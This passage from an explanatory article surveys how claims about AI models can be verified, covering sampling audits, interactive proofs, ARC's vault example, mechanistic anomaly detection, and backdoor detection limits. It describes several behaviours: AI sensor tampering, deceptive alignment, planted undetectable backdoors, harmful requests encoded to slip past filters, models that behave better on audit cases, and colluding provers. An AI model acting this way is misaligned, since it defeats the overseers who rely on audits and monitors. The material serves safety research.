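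Checking a claim that something never happens takes fewer samples. Suppose the company claims that its assistant never deletes a customer's files, and the auditor wants to reject this claim if deletions occur in more than 2 percent of cases. At that rate, 150 samples would all be free of deletions only 5 percent of the time, so 150 clean samples are good evidence for the claim, and the auditor can collect them without the company's help. The number of samples is proportional to 1/*g* here because one deletion refutes the claim, whereas one unfixed bug is hardly any evidence about whether the success rate is 90 percent or 87.

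The auditor can also avoid collecting 2,500 samples if it can choose cases from a list or generate them. An insurer with a numbered list of vaults can send a security firm 2,500 random numbers, ask for a report on each of those vaults, and visit 50. If a program turns random numbers into test cases, the auditor only has to generate the cases it checks. If the random numbers come from a lottery drawn after the company has fixed its model, the company can evaluate the 2,500 cases once, and any number of auditors can each check its claim with about 50 evaluations.

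But the result then applies to generated cases. Couteau and his co-authors warn that a generator can misrepresent the real population, especially its rarer members. Their protocols don't measure how much the generated cases differ from the real ones. With real data, each auditor has to collect its own sample, unless the auditors all trust someone else to collect one for them.

### When the two sides score differently

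Spot-checking as described would fail an honest company whose engineers sometimes disagree with the auditor's about whether a patch works. Suppose the two sides' scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, can differ completely on a fraction *ρ* of cases and by up to *γ* on the rest. Their average difference is then at most

*κ* = *ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)*γ*.

When the auditor scores the same cases, an honest company's average can come out *κ* further from the claim, and a dishonest company's average can come out *κ* closer to it. The gap that the auditor can see is therefore only *g* − 2*κ*. For *g* = 0.1 and simple pass-or-fail verdicts, again ignoring constants, the costs are as follows:

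| Share of cases with opposite verdicts | Remaining gap | Samples | Auditor's evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.10 | 100 | 10 |
| 2% | 0.06 | 280 | 28 |
| 4% | 0.02 | 2,500 | 250 |
| 5% | 0 | No guarantee | No guarantee |

For the coding assistant, where *g* was 0.02, opposite verdicts on 1 percent of the reports would leave no gap at all.

To allow for disagreement, Couteau and colleagues have the company state its total score for the sample, then the total for each half. The auditor picks one half at random, the company splits that half again, and so on down to a single case. Alice split her claim about primes in the same way, but here the auditor's random choices replace Bob's objections. The auditor scores the last case and records a mismatch with a probability equal to the difference between that score and the company's. The auditor repeats the procedure many times and accepts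 the total if the mismatch rate is no more than *g*/2. An honest company produces mismatches at a rate of at most about *κ*, while a false total produces them at a rate of at least about *g* − *κ*. With *g* = 0.1 and 2 percent disagreement, the auditor has to distinguish a mismatch rate of 2 percent from one of 8 percent.

The protocol takes *κ* as given, so the auditor has to learn it some other way. It also certifies the company's average by the company's own standards. If the company's engineers are a little more lenient than the auditor's, the certified rate will reflect the more lenient standard.

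### Two provers and one experiment

A second prover can reduce the number of evaluations further. Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2026), in *Refereed Learning*, consider a researcher who wants to know which of two models better predicts how proteins interact. Testing a single prediction may require making the proteins, purifying them and imaging them with an electron microscope. With one untrusted prover, the researcher needs to run about 50 experiments, on proteins the prover doesn't know about, to find a model whose error rate is within 0.02 of the better one's.

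Suppose instead that two provers compete and at least one is honest. The researcher sends both the same 2,500 proteins, and each reports the models' predictions and the true interactions. If the reports agree, both are right, because at least one came from an honest prover. If they differ, the researcher tests one disputed value and uses all the data from whichever prover was right about it, so checking takes at most one experiment.

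The provers still have to run many experiments, but they can run fewer if the researcher accepts a looser standard. Suppose the researcher allows the chosen model's error rate to be up to 1.5 times the better model's, plus 0.02. Only proteins on which the models disagree can show which is better, so the provers find those first and run experiments on a few of them. Ignoring constants, about 250 proteins and 5 experiments by the provers are then enough.

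In the example, the researcher specifies which proteins are of interest, so drawing a sample takes little effort. A researcher who knows the population only through samples needs at least about 1/*η* samples to come within *η* of the better model's error rate, even with two provers. The method also relies heavily on one prover being honest. If two AI systems made the same mistake or colluded, their reports would match and the researcher would never run the experiment.

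### Showing that nothing better exists

A customer may also want to know whether a model is as good as it could be. Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020), in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, call the task of checking this *PAC verification*, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". A prover offers a rule for labelling cases and claims that it does about as well as the best rule in some class. With high probability, the verifier must either reject the offer or end up with a rule whose error rate is at most

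*α* × (the best error rate in the class) + *ε*,

where *α* is 1 or slightly more and *ε* is small. This must hold whatever the prover does. The definition also requires that an honest prover can succeed, and that it needs only a reasonable amount of data and computation.

A proof that the prover ran its training program correctly wouldn't be enough, because the training data may have been skewed or the training may have got stuck at a poor result.

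Measuring a rule's error rate is easy. If it turns out to be 15 percent, though, the rule may be excellent for its class or very poor, and the verifier has to find out whether any other rule in the class does much better. (If everyone knows that some rule in the class makes no errors, the problem disappears. The verifier can just measure the error rate, which takes the same number of samples however large the class is.)

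For some classes of rules, a prover can give evidence that is easy to check that no rule has an error rate below a certain level. Suppose each rule predicts that a machine will fail if its temperature is above some cut-off. The prover points out that 10 percent of all cases are failures below 60 degrees and another 10 percent are machines that kept running above 70. A cut-off below 60 is wrong about all the machines that kept running above 70, and any higher cut-off is wrong about all the failures below 60. Every cut-off is therefore wrong in at least 10 percent of cases, and the verifier only has to confirm the two percentages.

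Goldwasser and colleagues extend this to rules with *d* separate cut-offs, each for its own range. The prover supplies *d* such pairs of percentages, and the verifier checks them together by testing whether its samples fit the claimed distribution of errors. Verification takes about √*d* samples, while learning a good rule takes about *d*. With 10,000 cut-offs, that is roughly 100 samples instead of 10,000. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) shows that PAC verification in general is closely related to this kind of test.

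For other classes, a prover hardly helps. Goldwasser and her co-authors construct a class in which the correct label is always "yes", but every rule in it wrongly answers "no" for half of the possible items. The best rule is the one whose wrong half comes up least often. To recognise it, the verifier has to learn which items are common, which takes about as many samples as finding the rule without help.

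A verifier can also make do with a less demanding kind of data than a learner. Some learning methods require labels for cases the learner chooses, while the verifier may only have labels for random cases. The verifier can then ask the prover for the chosen labels, arranging its questions so that its own data already answers a random few. The prover doesn't know which questions these are, so it risks getting caught whenever it lies.

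The number of labelled examples needed depends heavily on whether the honest prover must be efficient. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (Gur, Jahanara and colleagues, 2024) proves that without this requirement, a constant number is enough for any class. A prover with unlimited resources could send a table of the correct label for every possible case, and the verifier could catch a table with many errors by checking it against a few random examples. But no real prover could write out such a table for photographs.

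### A fair lottery and a rigged one

In many of these cases, the prover reduces the verifier's work on each sample, but the verifier still has to draw most of the samples. Canonne, Polgar and colleagues (2026) show in *Verification of Statistical Properties* that the verifier can also need far fewer samples, depending on which answer the prover is trying to prove.

Suppose the operator of a lottery with a million tickets claims that it is fair, meaning that every ticket is equally likely to win. In a rigged version, only half of the tickets can win. An auditor who doesn't know which half can't learn anything from a single winning number, so the only evidence is how often numbers repeat. After 100 draws, the chance of seeing no repeats is at least 99 percent, whether the lottery is fair or rigged. After 1,000 draws, a fair lottery produces an average of 0.5 repeated pairs and a rigged one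 produces an average of 1, so a difference starts to show. In general, an auditor working alone needs on the order of √*k* draws for *k* tickets.

The operator can't reduce this number, even by answering questions about the lottery. Chiesa and Gur first proved this with a *simulation argument*. Suppose some protocol could verify fairness with 100 draws. An honest operator of a fair lottery knows only that all the tickets have equal chances, so the auditor can work out how that operator would answer any question. (Only draws count here, not computation.) The auditor could therefore run the protocol alone, supplying the operator's answers. If the lottery is fair, these answers match the honest operator's, so the protocol accepts. If it is rigged, a dishonest operator could have given the same answers, so the protocol rejects. The auditor would then have tested the lottery without help using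 100 draws, which is impossible.

Now suppose an insider wants to prove that the lottery is rigged. The auditor can adapt the gemmologist's test with the two stones. A secret coin toss decides whether the auditor sends the insider a real winning number or one picked at random from the full million, and the insider has to say which it is. An insider who knows which half of the tickets can win answers "real" whenever the number is in that half. The insider is then right about every real number and about half of the made-up ones, or 75 percent of the time overall. If the lottery is fair, real and made-up numbers come from the same distribution, so nobody can do better than 50 percent in the long run.

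For a distribution at distance *D* from uniform, the best possible success rate is (1 + *D*)/2. If the auditor plays 50 rounds and accepts when the insider gets at least 32 right, each kind of error has a probability of about 3 percent. This takes about 25 real draws, since a coin flip decides whether each round uses one, and the number would not increase if the lottery had a billion tickets.

The auditor can't also play this insider's part, because the auditor doesn't know which tickets can win. The insider has useful knowledge to demonstrate, whereas the honest operator of a fair lottery doesn't. The insider's answers also reveal almost nothing, since the auditor already knows the right answer to each question. This matters to Canonne and colleagues, whose main example is a company that wants to convince buyers that its data contains interesting patterns without handing the data over first.

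These are the numbers of samples needed for a million items, ignoring constant factors. The second row comes from earlier results summarized in *Differentially Private Verification of Distribution Properties* (2026).

| Claim | Without a prover | With a prover |
|---|---|---|
| All items are equally likely | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| The distance from uniform, or the number of items that ever occur, is roughly a stated value | 72,000 | 1,000 |
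| The distribution is far from uniform, as opposed to close to it | 72,000 | A few dozen, for any number of items |

The trick works for many other types of distribution. If a verifier can learn any distribution of a certain type from a few samples, it can also verify from a few samples that a distribution is far from that type. The verifier first learns the closest match it can find. If the match is clearly not of that type, the verifier accepts the claim. Otherwise, it plays the guessing game with samples from the match in place of the made-up lottery numbers. Verifying that a distribution does belong to such a type still takes about √*k* samples if the type includes the uniform distribution.

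Like the gemmologist's test, the guessing game depends on hiding the coin, and Chiesa and Gur prove that large reductions in the number of samples require this kind of secrecy. If the verifier reveals its random choices as it makes them, the number of samples multiplied by the number of bits exchanged can't be much lower than the number of samples needed without a prover. They also show that if the prover writes out the whole distribution, the verifier can check any property with about √*k* samples, by reading the property off the description and testing whether its own samples fit.

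These results are fairly encouraging for someone who suspects that a set of readings is false. A prover who knows of a strong statistical irregularity in the readings can demonstrate it with little data, but one who wants to show that there is no irregularity may not be able to reduce the number of samples the verifier needs, even if that is true. However, the guessing game can't expose a forgery that has the same statistics as genuine readings.

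### Samples the prover cannot touch

All of these protocols assume that the verifier's own samples are genuine. The prover may know the entire distribution and have unlimited computing power, but it can't change what the verifier draws. (If it can, the pairs of worlds with identical readings come back.)

Auditing a model also requires that the model stay the same. Couteau and colleagues exclude companies that change their model after seeing the audit cases, and they assume the auditor collects the cases after training, so the model can't have learned the answers. An assistant that could recognise the auditor's bug reports and try harder on them would also break the assumptions, because it would succeed more often on those reports than on ordinary customers' reports.

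Canonne and colleagues think a buyer could get genuine samples of data that only the seller has. The seller would commit to the whole dataset in advance, then reveal a few records that the buyer picks at random. This is realistic for a few dozen records, but if each buyer needed a thousand, the seller would soon have given away a large part of what it was selling.

They also suggest, as future work, having the buyer use real samples in only some rounds and invented ones in the rest, without telling the seller which are which. If the seller loses enough from a rejection, it should answer every question as though the sample were real. The vault's owner used the same idea by visiting on random nights.

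A commitment prevents the seller from changing its records once the buyer starts asking questions, but the records may already have been false. Suppose the security firm commits to a year of footage from the vault, and the owner picks 50 nights at random to watch. This is a fair sample of the footage, but if the firm forged it all before committing, the footage will show the diamond on all 50 nights, whether or not it was in the vault. To get a fair sample of what was in the vault, the owner has to pick 50 nights in advance, keep them secret from the firm, and visit the vault on those nights.

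## Can a real result and a faked one be told apart when the readings are the same?

An owner who can't visit the vault may still be able to look inside the AI system that runs it. Real and forged footage may look the same, but the plans behind them differ, and the system's predictor has to calculate the footage from the plan. That calculation presumably involves a diamond staying where it is in one case and a photograph over the lens in the other. If the owner could detect this difference inside the predictor, they could tell the real result from the faked one even though the readings match.

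One approach is to train a second model, a *reporter*, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" from the predictor's internal calculations. People can supply the right answers for cases they understand. But as the 2021 report that introduced the vault explains, two kinds of reporter would do equally well on those cases. A *direct translator* answers according to what the predictor's calculations represent, while a *human simulator* answers with what a person watching the footage would believe. They disagree only when the footage would fool people, and people can't supply the right answers in those cases. Developers need the direct translator to elicit the predictor's latent knowledge, but the human simulator may be easier to learn if the predictor represents the world in terms that are hard to translate into human ones.

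### The normal reason for a good reading

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) proposes a method, called *mechanistic anomaly detection*, that needs no examples of tampering. The owner collects cases in which the diamond appears on camera and really is there. The predictor's forecasts for these cases follow a specific pattern in which millions of pixels form a diamond, cameras at different angles agree, and the stone looks the same from one frame to the next. Researchers look for an explanation of how the predictor's *weights*, the numbers set by training, produce this pattern. When the predictor forecasts that the cameras will show a diamond under a new plan, they check whether the same explanation applies. If it doesn't, they reject the plan.

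One explanation for why the diamond appears on camera is that the cameras pick up light from a stable arrangement of atoms. This explanation doesn't apply to the photograph, because the light no longer comes from those atoms. It also doesn't apply if a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, even if the fake is identical down to the last atom. Atoms in a diamond normally stay in place because small disturbances don't shift them, whereas the swap is a huge disturbance that happens to leave the arrangement unchanged. It may be impossible in principle to steal the diamond while it stays on camera for the normal reason. If so, we could define "not stealing the diamond" as keeping it on camera for that reason.

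Let *f*(*x*) be how strongly the predictor forecasts a diamond on camera under plan *x*. Over the trusted cases, *f* varies around some average. For a new plan *x*\*, we want to know how much of the difference between *f*(*x*\*) and that average the normal explanation accounts for. Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs, but how unusual a plan looks doesn't reliably show whether it works in the normal way.

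The Alignment Research Center suggests testing this in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. A small pattern called a glider travels diagonally across the grid. Two sensors each report whether one cell is alive, and in every training case the second sensor fires 200 steps after the first because a single glider has travelled from one to the other. In a new case, two separate gliders hit the sensors 200 steps apart. The readings are the same, but a good method should detect from the model's internal calculations that their cause has changed.

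The method assumes that every trusted case is genuine. It also needs a definition of "explanation", which researchers don't yet have. Requiring a proof would be too strict, since nobody expects to prove from a large network's weights that a diamond present now will probably be there a second later. The explanation also has to be general enough. If every trusted case involves a locked door and the explanation includes the lock, the method would wrongly flag a plan that posts a guard instead.

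### A number that passes for prime

Even with a good explanation, checking whether it still applies might take too long. In a 2022 post for the Alignment Research Center, Christiano asked whether there is always an efficient way to tell apart two clearly different mechanisms that produce the same output. His best candidate for a hard case comes from number theory.

Fermat's primality test takes a number *n* and a smaller number *a*, called the base. It raises *a* to the power *n* and divides the result by *n*. If the remainder is *a*, then *n* passes. Primes pass with every base, and most other numbers fail after a few bases are tried. For example, 15 fails with base 2, because 2¹⁵ is 32,768, which leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 15.

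The number 561 passes the Fermat primality test with every base, although it equals 3 × 11 × 17. For any prime *p*, raising a number to the power *p* − 1 leaves remainder 1 on division by *p*, unless *p* divides the number. For 3, 11 and 17, those powers are 2, 10 and 16, which all divide 560. Take any base *a*. If one of the three primes divides *a*, then *a* and *a*⁵⁶¹ both leave remainder 0 on division by that prime. Otherwise *a*⁵⁶⁰ leaves remainder 1, so *a*⁵⁶¹ leaves the same remainder as *a*. Two numbers that leave the same remainders on division by 3, 11 and 17 also leave the same remainder on division by 561, so *a*⁵⁶¹ and *a* do too, which is what the test checks.

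Numbers like this are called *Carmichael numbers*. A prime passes because it has no smaller factors that could make it fail, while a Carmichael number has such factors but their effects cancel out. There are 78,498 primes below a million and only 43 Carmichael numbers, so someone who tests numbers at random could easily conclude that only primes pass. Suppose this person then defines a prime as any number that passes, and has a computer search for a prime above 17 that is a multiple of 17. No such prime exists, and the smallest number that meets the condition and passes with every base is 561, a Carmichael number.

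| Numbers | The vault |
|---|---|
| The number passes Fermat's test | The predictor forecasts footage of a diamond |
| The number is prime | The diamond is in the vault |
| The number is a Carmichael number | Someone has forged the footage |
| A search for numbers that pass and also meet a further condition | A search for plans that look good and that the system can carry out |

If every good predictor resembled Fermat's test, a predictor could correctly forecast footage of a diamond, real or forged, without containing anything that distinguishes the two cases. Christiano finds this situation extremely weird. In some sense, the system wouldn't "know" whether the diamond was there, so even an honest system couldn't report whether it was. He thinks developers should avoid this situation even if, as some people might say, it isn't really a failure of alignment, because a system could still disempower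 people without "knowing" that it was doing so.

### Better tests exist

The analogy is weak in an obvious place, which is that mathematicians can tell 561 from a prime very quickly. The *Miller–Rabin test* also looks at the steps on the way to the final power. Since 560 is 16 × 35, we can start with 2³⁵ and keep squaring:

| Power of 2 | Remainder on division by 561 |
|---|---|
| 2³⁵ | 263 |
| 2⁷⁰ | 166 |
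| 2¹⁴⁰ | 67 |
| 2²⁸⁰ | 1 |
| 2⁵⁶⁰ | 1 |

The third row shows that 561 is not prime. The square of 67 is 4,489, which is 8 × 561 + 1, so it leaves remainder 1 when divided by 561. If *n* is an odd prime, the only remainders whose squares leave remainder 1 are 1 and *n* − 1, and 67 is neither 1 nor 560. In this case the result also reveals factors of 561. The number 67² − 1 is a multiple of 561 and equals 66 × 68, and 561 shares the factor 33 with 66 and the factor 17 with 68.

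So the two mechanisms can be distinguished after all, and in 2022 Christiano knew of no distinct mechanisms that couldn't be. He took this as weak evidence that distinct mechanisms can always be distinguished. That claim covers every possible circuit and would have consequences for number theory and much else. Nobody had precisely defined "distinct mechanisms" either, so few people could look for counterexamples.

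Christiano also worried that training might find the predictor without finding the better test. Roughly the same thing happened in mathematics, where Fermat's test was known for centuries before anyone had a fast test that also handles Carmichael numbers, in the 1970s. An automatic method for turning Fermat's test into a better one would have to discover something fundamental about primes without using any facts about numbers. Christiano hoped that a better test might take very little extra information to specify, for instance by pointing to parts of Fermat's test and adding an instruction such as "randomise these parts". One modern test looks promising in this respect. It replaces the number *a* in Fermat's test with the expression *a* + *X*, where *X* is an unknown, and checks whether (*a* + *X*)ⁿ equals *a* + *X*ⁿ, ignoring multiples of *n*. But he had no general method for finding better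 tests.

Overall, he guessed there was a 20 percent chance that some formal version of "all distinct mechanisms are distinguishable" is true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. This was a personal estimate about a claim nobody had yet stated exactly, so it shouldn't carry much weight, but it does show how uncertain the method's main proponent was about its foundations.

### If no efficient method can find the difference

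Several other approaches to alignment would fail along with anomaly detection. One is to design a *loss function*, the score that training tries to lower, so that honest answers get the lowest loss. If no efficient calculation gives the honest answer, training can't find one, so this approach can't produce an honest reporter. Interpretability, the study of how networks compute their outputs, has the same problem. If there were no better primality tests, someone could understand every step of Fermat's test and still not know whether a large number that passes it is prime.

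Debate would suffer too. If the most effective plans come from an opaque predictor and nobody can tell why it forecasts good footage, neither debater can explain to the judge what a plan really does. Christiano points out that debate might fail more mildly, by producing systems that avoid such plans and are therefore less capable. This could still be disastrous if less careful developers used the opaque predictor. Even on these pessimistic assumptions, he thinks the problem might stay manageable for a long time, possibly until systems are well beyond human abilities.

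One fallback is to make fooling the sensors harder than doing the task. Another relies on the difference between predicting and planning. If the sensors are good enough that competent plans almost never fool them by accident, a system that keeps proposing plans that fool them is probably aiming to do so. The planner might therefore have to distinguish forged footage from real footage, even if the predictor can't. Christiano considers this the hard part of the argument, since a system might also come up with successful plans without distinguishing why they succeed. But he couldn't easily adapt the primality example to this setting, which suggests that planning may differ from prediction here.

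A third fallback starts from the intuition that an AI system that tampers with sensors must "know" it is tampering. Researchers would have to define knowledge so that dangerous systems count as having it, design a method that detects any tampering a system knows about, and check that the system understands its situation well enough for the method to apply. For instance, they might monitor how hard it is for the system to answer questions about what is happening in the world and treat any increase in difficulty as a warning.

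This intuition has some merit. Being prime is a property with little internal structure, whereas a diamond has a shape, a weight and a history, and affects other things in the room. A predictor that tracks all this captures much more of what a diamond is than Fermat's test captures of what a prime is. But researchers would need to define "knows" before they could turn the intuition into a guarantee.

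### Hidden triggers

People can prove things about hidden mechanisms by studying *backdoors*, which are changes to a model that make it behave differently on inputs that activate a secret trigger. A backdoored model has two mechanisms by construction, the ordinary one and the planted one, so it is easy to check whether a detection method works.

*Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2025) defines a game between an attacker and a defender. A program *f* might take a code and determine whether the vault's door opens.

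1. The attacker chooses *f* from some agreed class of programs, and chooses how often each input occurs.
2. Chance picks an input, *x*\*, to be the trigger.
3. The attacker picks a second program from the class, *f*\*, which must give a different output from *f* on the trigger but may differ from *f* on at most a fraction *ε* of inputs.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives *f* with an ordinary random input, or *f*\* with the trigger.
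5. The defender, who can read the whole program, says which it is.

The class is *ε-defendable* with confidence 1 − *δ* if some detection method wins with probability at least 1 − *δ*, even when the attacker knows the method in advance. The attacker must choose *f* before learning the trigger. Otherwise the attacker could start with a program that is odd at the trigger and replace it with one that isn't, and the defender couldn't tell whether the attacker had added an oddity or removed one.

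When the defender has unlimited computing time, the answer depends on the class's *VC dimension*, *d*, a measure of flexibility equal to the size of the largest set of inputs that programs in the class can label in every possible way. If the backdoor affects a fraction *ε* of inputs, the defender can win with probability at least 1 − 15*dε*. The defender can't guarantee more than 1 − (*d* − 1)*ε*/2, or one half if that is larger, since guessing always wins half the time. With a VC dimension of 1,000 and a backdoor that affects one input in a million, the best guarantee is between 98.5 and 99.95 percent. If the backdoor affects one input in a thousand, the defender may do no better than guessing.

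The defender relearns the program several times from small random samples of its behaviour, and uses the relearned versions to predict its output on the suspicious input. A rare backdoor usually doesn't show up in a small sample, so the relearned versions usually lack it. If most of them give a different output from the program's, the defender flags the input. In general the relearning takes exponential time, but the defence is efficient for any class of programs that an algorithm can learn efficiently.

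Sometimes the defender can also win without relearning anything. A *decision tree* applies a series of yes-or-no tests to its input until it reaches an answer. A backdoor that affects very few inputs needs many tests to single them out. For trees with at most 1,000 possible endpoints, and backdoors that change fewer than one in ten billion equally likely inputs, the defender can flag any input that goes through 17 or more different tests. This is right at least 99 percent of the time and takes no longer than running the tree once. Christiano and colleagues call such a defence *mechanistic* because it relies on how the program arrived at its output rather than what it does with other inputs.

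An example by Thomas Read shows how a mechanistic defence can go wrong. An ordinary formula for 100 switches outputs 1 when the last two switches are on. A backdoored version also outputs 1 when the first 99 are on and the last is off, which is just one setting in 2¹⁰⁰. Written in the obvious way, the backdoored formula has a part that is active only when the first 99 switches are all on, and this almost never happens by chance. But Read rearranged the formula so that every step in it receives every combination of inputs at least an eighth of the time. A defender who looked for unusual activity one step at a time would find none. (Rewriting the formula before inspecting it might help.)

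### Programs that nobody can read

Obfuscation makes the defender's job much harder. An *indistinguishability obfuscator* rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but is very hard to understand. If two programs of the same size behave the same, no efficient procedure can tell which one an obfuscated version came from. Cryptographers have built an obfuscator whose security rests on well-studied assumptions.

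Christiano and colleagues use it to prove that the class of all programs of reasonable size is not efficiently defendable. The proof needs a *pseudorandom function*, which uses a secret key to produce outputs that look random to anyone without the key. The key must also be one that can be "punctured" at one input. The punctured key gives the right outputs everywhere else, but the output at the punctured input still looks random to anyone holding that key.

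The attacker's original program is an obfuscated version of the function with its full key. Once the attacker knows the trigger, two other programs are possible, both using a key punctured at the trigger with the missing output written in by hand. One has the correct output there, and the other has the opposite output, which is the backdoor. The program with the correct output behaves exactly like the original, so obfuscation prevents any efficient method from telling those two apart. No efficient method can tell the correct output from the opposite one either, because that would mean predicting the function at the punctured input. So an efficient defender can do no better than guess whether the program is backdoored, even with the entire program and the trigger.

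A defender with unlimited time would almost always win this game, because the backdoor affects only one input in an enormous number. The program contains all the evidence, but extracting it takes too much computation. This is close to the example Christiano lacked in 2022, though someone with a secret key had to build it on purpose.

Finding a backdoor is even harder without a suspicious input. Christiano and colleagues summarise 2022 work in which Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir planted undetectable backdoors in machine-learning models. Some of these backdoors use *digital signatures*, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The attacker can make small changes to any input so that it carries a valid signature, and the model then gives the output the attacker wants. Someone who can only run the model can't feasibly find any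 input on which it differs from a clean one. For some models, even someone who can read all the weights can't tell the two apart.

The same researchers found that a defender may be able to remove a backdoor without detecting it. If a model is smooth enough, meaning that small changes to the input rarely change the output much, the defender can turn it into a model without a backdoor. Later work does something similar for several simple classes of functions. The defender runs the possibly corrupted model on a number of inputs and uses the results to compute an output that is accurate on average. For the vault, this would mean replacing the suspicious forecast with a trustworthy one without establishing whether the original was false.

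Developers also use filters that inspect an AI system's inputs or outputs. Großmann describes a 2026 paper by Ball and colleagues, who constructed language models for which no efficient input filter can tell harmful requests from harmless ones. They also found settings in which filtering outputs is infeasible. If a filter uses much less computation than the model, a harmful request can be written in a code that the model has time to break and the filter doesn't.

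### Tampering that nobody planted

The vault case involves no attacker with a secret key, so the results about backdoors, both encouraging and discouraging, don't apply to it directly.

Christiano and colleagues study backdoors partly as an analogy for *deceptive alignment*, in which an AI system cooperates when it sees signs that it is in training and stops when it doesn't. The cooperative system corresponds to *f*, the deceptive one to *f*\*, and an input that sets off the bad behaviour to the trigger. They acknowledge that the analogy breaks down because their trigger is random, and the trigger need not be random in a system that becomes deceptive by itself. It need not be random in the vault's search either, since the search picks plans based on their footage.

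Relearning the system may not help much either. It works as a defence because a fresh model is unlikely to learn a backdoor that someone put at a random place. But if ordinary training produced the deception, training another model in a similar way could easily produce it again. A mechanistic defence is more likely to carry over, because the part of a system that detects whether it is in training is active on some inputs and inactive on others, however it arose. But there are few examples of such defences, and decision trees are far simpler than neural networks.

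The discouraging proofs show, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient method can find hidden behaviour in every program just by inspecting the finished program. A method that works on neural networks will therefore have to depend on something particular about them or how they were made. Ordinary training is very unlikely to produce an obfuscated pseudorandom function, but trained networks are hard to read even when nobody has scrambled them, so a milder, accidental kind of obfuscation is a realistic worry.

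Unlike the defender in the game, developers have access to the whole of training. In the obfuscation proof, a defender who had the original key could easily detect the trigger by comparing the program's output with the correct output. Training records might serve the same purpose for a neural network, but no one has yet shown how to use them this way.

The barriers to filtering depend on someone hiding a message, so they would matter for a system that deliberately concealed its tampering but matter little for one that ends up using a photograph because photographs score well.

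### Does every surprising regularity have an explanation?

Since 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has worked mostly on explanations themselves. If a predictor's accuracy had no explanation, there would be no normal reason against which to compare anything.

The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's proposal that if something in mathematics looks like an outrageous coincidence, there is a reason for it. For example, if 11 percent of the digits of π turned out to be 3s instead of the expected 10 percent, mathematicians would expect to find a reason, even if it fell short of a proof.

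ARC turned this into a conjecture about *reversible circuits*, which never give the same output for two different inputs. A circuit with 30-bit inputs and outputs has about a million inputs that end in ten zeros. If the circuit scrambled its inputs at random, about a thousand of these would give outputs that also end in ten zeros, and the chance that none did would be about 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵. Yet for some circuits, none do. One such circuit flips every bit, so an input that ends in ten zeros gives an output that ends in ten ones.

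The conjecture is that there is a fast verifier that accepts every circuit with the property when given the right short piece of advice, but rejects 99 percent of random circuits whatever advice it is given. The advice only has to point out a structure that could plausibly produce the property. It need not prove that the circuit has the property, because the verifier may accept some circuits that lack it. The conjecture would be much stronger if the verifier had to reject every circuit without the property. It would then be equivalent to NP = coNP, which ARC's researchers, like most theorists, think is false.

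The evidence so far is thin. In the discussion under *A computational no-coincidence principle*, ARC's researchers report that when they randomly generated small circuits with the property, the structure responsible was always obvious. An earlier version of the conjecture, about counting triangles in networks, turned out to be true, but for an uninteresting reason. The researchers also say that many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false. One commenter argues that most facts about arbitrary computations have no explanation shorter than carrying out the computation. ARC replies that this may well hold for mildly surprising facts, such as a program that happens to stop after exactly 100 steps. But the property in the conjecture is so improbable that chance shouldn't produce it even once among all circuits of reasonable size.

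A neural network that predicts footage accurately is surprising too, since one with random weights wouldn't. But the conjecture would only establish that short advice exists here. Researchers would still have to find the advice and use it to tell the diamond from the photograph.

### What has become of the programme

In late 2025, the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* announced the more concrete goal of predicting a network's behaviour from its weights at least as well as one could by running it on random inputs. The prediction must be *mechanistic*, meaning that it never assumes unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour.

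The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (June 2026) gives an example. How many of the first 2³⁰ numbers, about a billion, have an even number of prime factors? Suppose someone checks 1,000 of them and finds 520. Sampling would put the overall figure at 52 percent. A mechanistic estimate starts from the presumption that half of all numbers qualify and that one number's result is no guide to another's. The 20 extra cases then count only for themselves, and the estimate becomes 50.000002 percent. (If the presumption is wrong, someone has to point out the structure that makes it wrong.)

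This approach suits AI systems better than it suits numbers, where it seems strange. Training has adjusted a network's weights to make its behaviour look good, and possibly to fool people, so good behaviour in tests is poor evidence about anything else. Nature hasn't been through such a process, so the Alignment Research Center accepts learning from samples what kinds of input occur in the world, as long as the analysis of the network itself is mechanistic.

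*Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (Hilton, 2026) makes progress on an early part of this problem. It reports a way to estimate the average output of a simple kind of neural network without running it. For wide networks, the estimates are more accurate than those from sampling, but the method was applied to untrained networks with random weights. Hilton compares the result to part of the base case of a proof by induction, and expects the remaining step, which would cover trained networks, to be much harder.

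The Alignment Research Center (ARC) says mechanistic anomaly detection is now an optional part of its plan and mostly on hold, because nobody has managed to turn it into a well-defined conjecture, let alone find serious evidence for one. ARC's main plan is to estimate how likely a system is to do something catastrophic, then train the system to lower that estimate. Because obfuscation could in the worst case make a finished network unreadable, ARC intends to watch training as it happens and record each new structure as it appears in the weights.

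*Obstacles in ARC's agenda* raises a difficulty for both plans. An explanation of why a network does well in training needn't mention what the network would do elsewhere, because that doesn't affect its performance in training. The explanation would have to cover a hidden plan to deceive but leave out countless other things that are equally irrelevant to performance, and it isn't obvious what would make it do both. According to a reply added in 2026, ARC now has much clearer answers to most such questions, though the reply doesn't claim that they will reassure everyone.

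In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano, who came back to lead ARC that year, describes its work as two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he considers very likely. The second is that finding an explanation isn't much harder than finding the phenomenon, so the kind of search that trains networks could also explain them. He gives this second bet less than even odds. He thinks ARC has about a 10 percent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete.

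Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly to understand networks fully but now focuses on work that could help with safety within about 18 months. Part of the reason is urgency, since the company's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and people who monitor only the written reasoning may therefore miss more.

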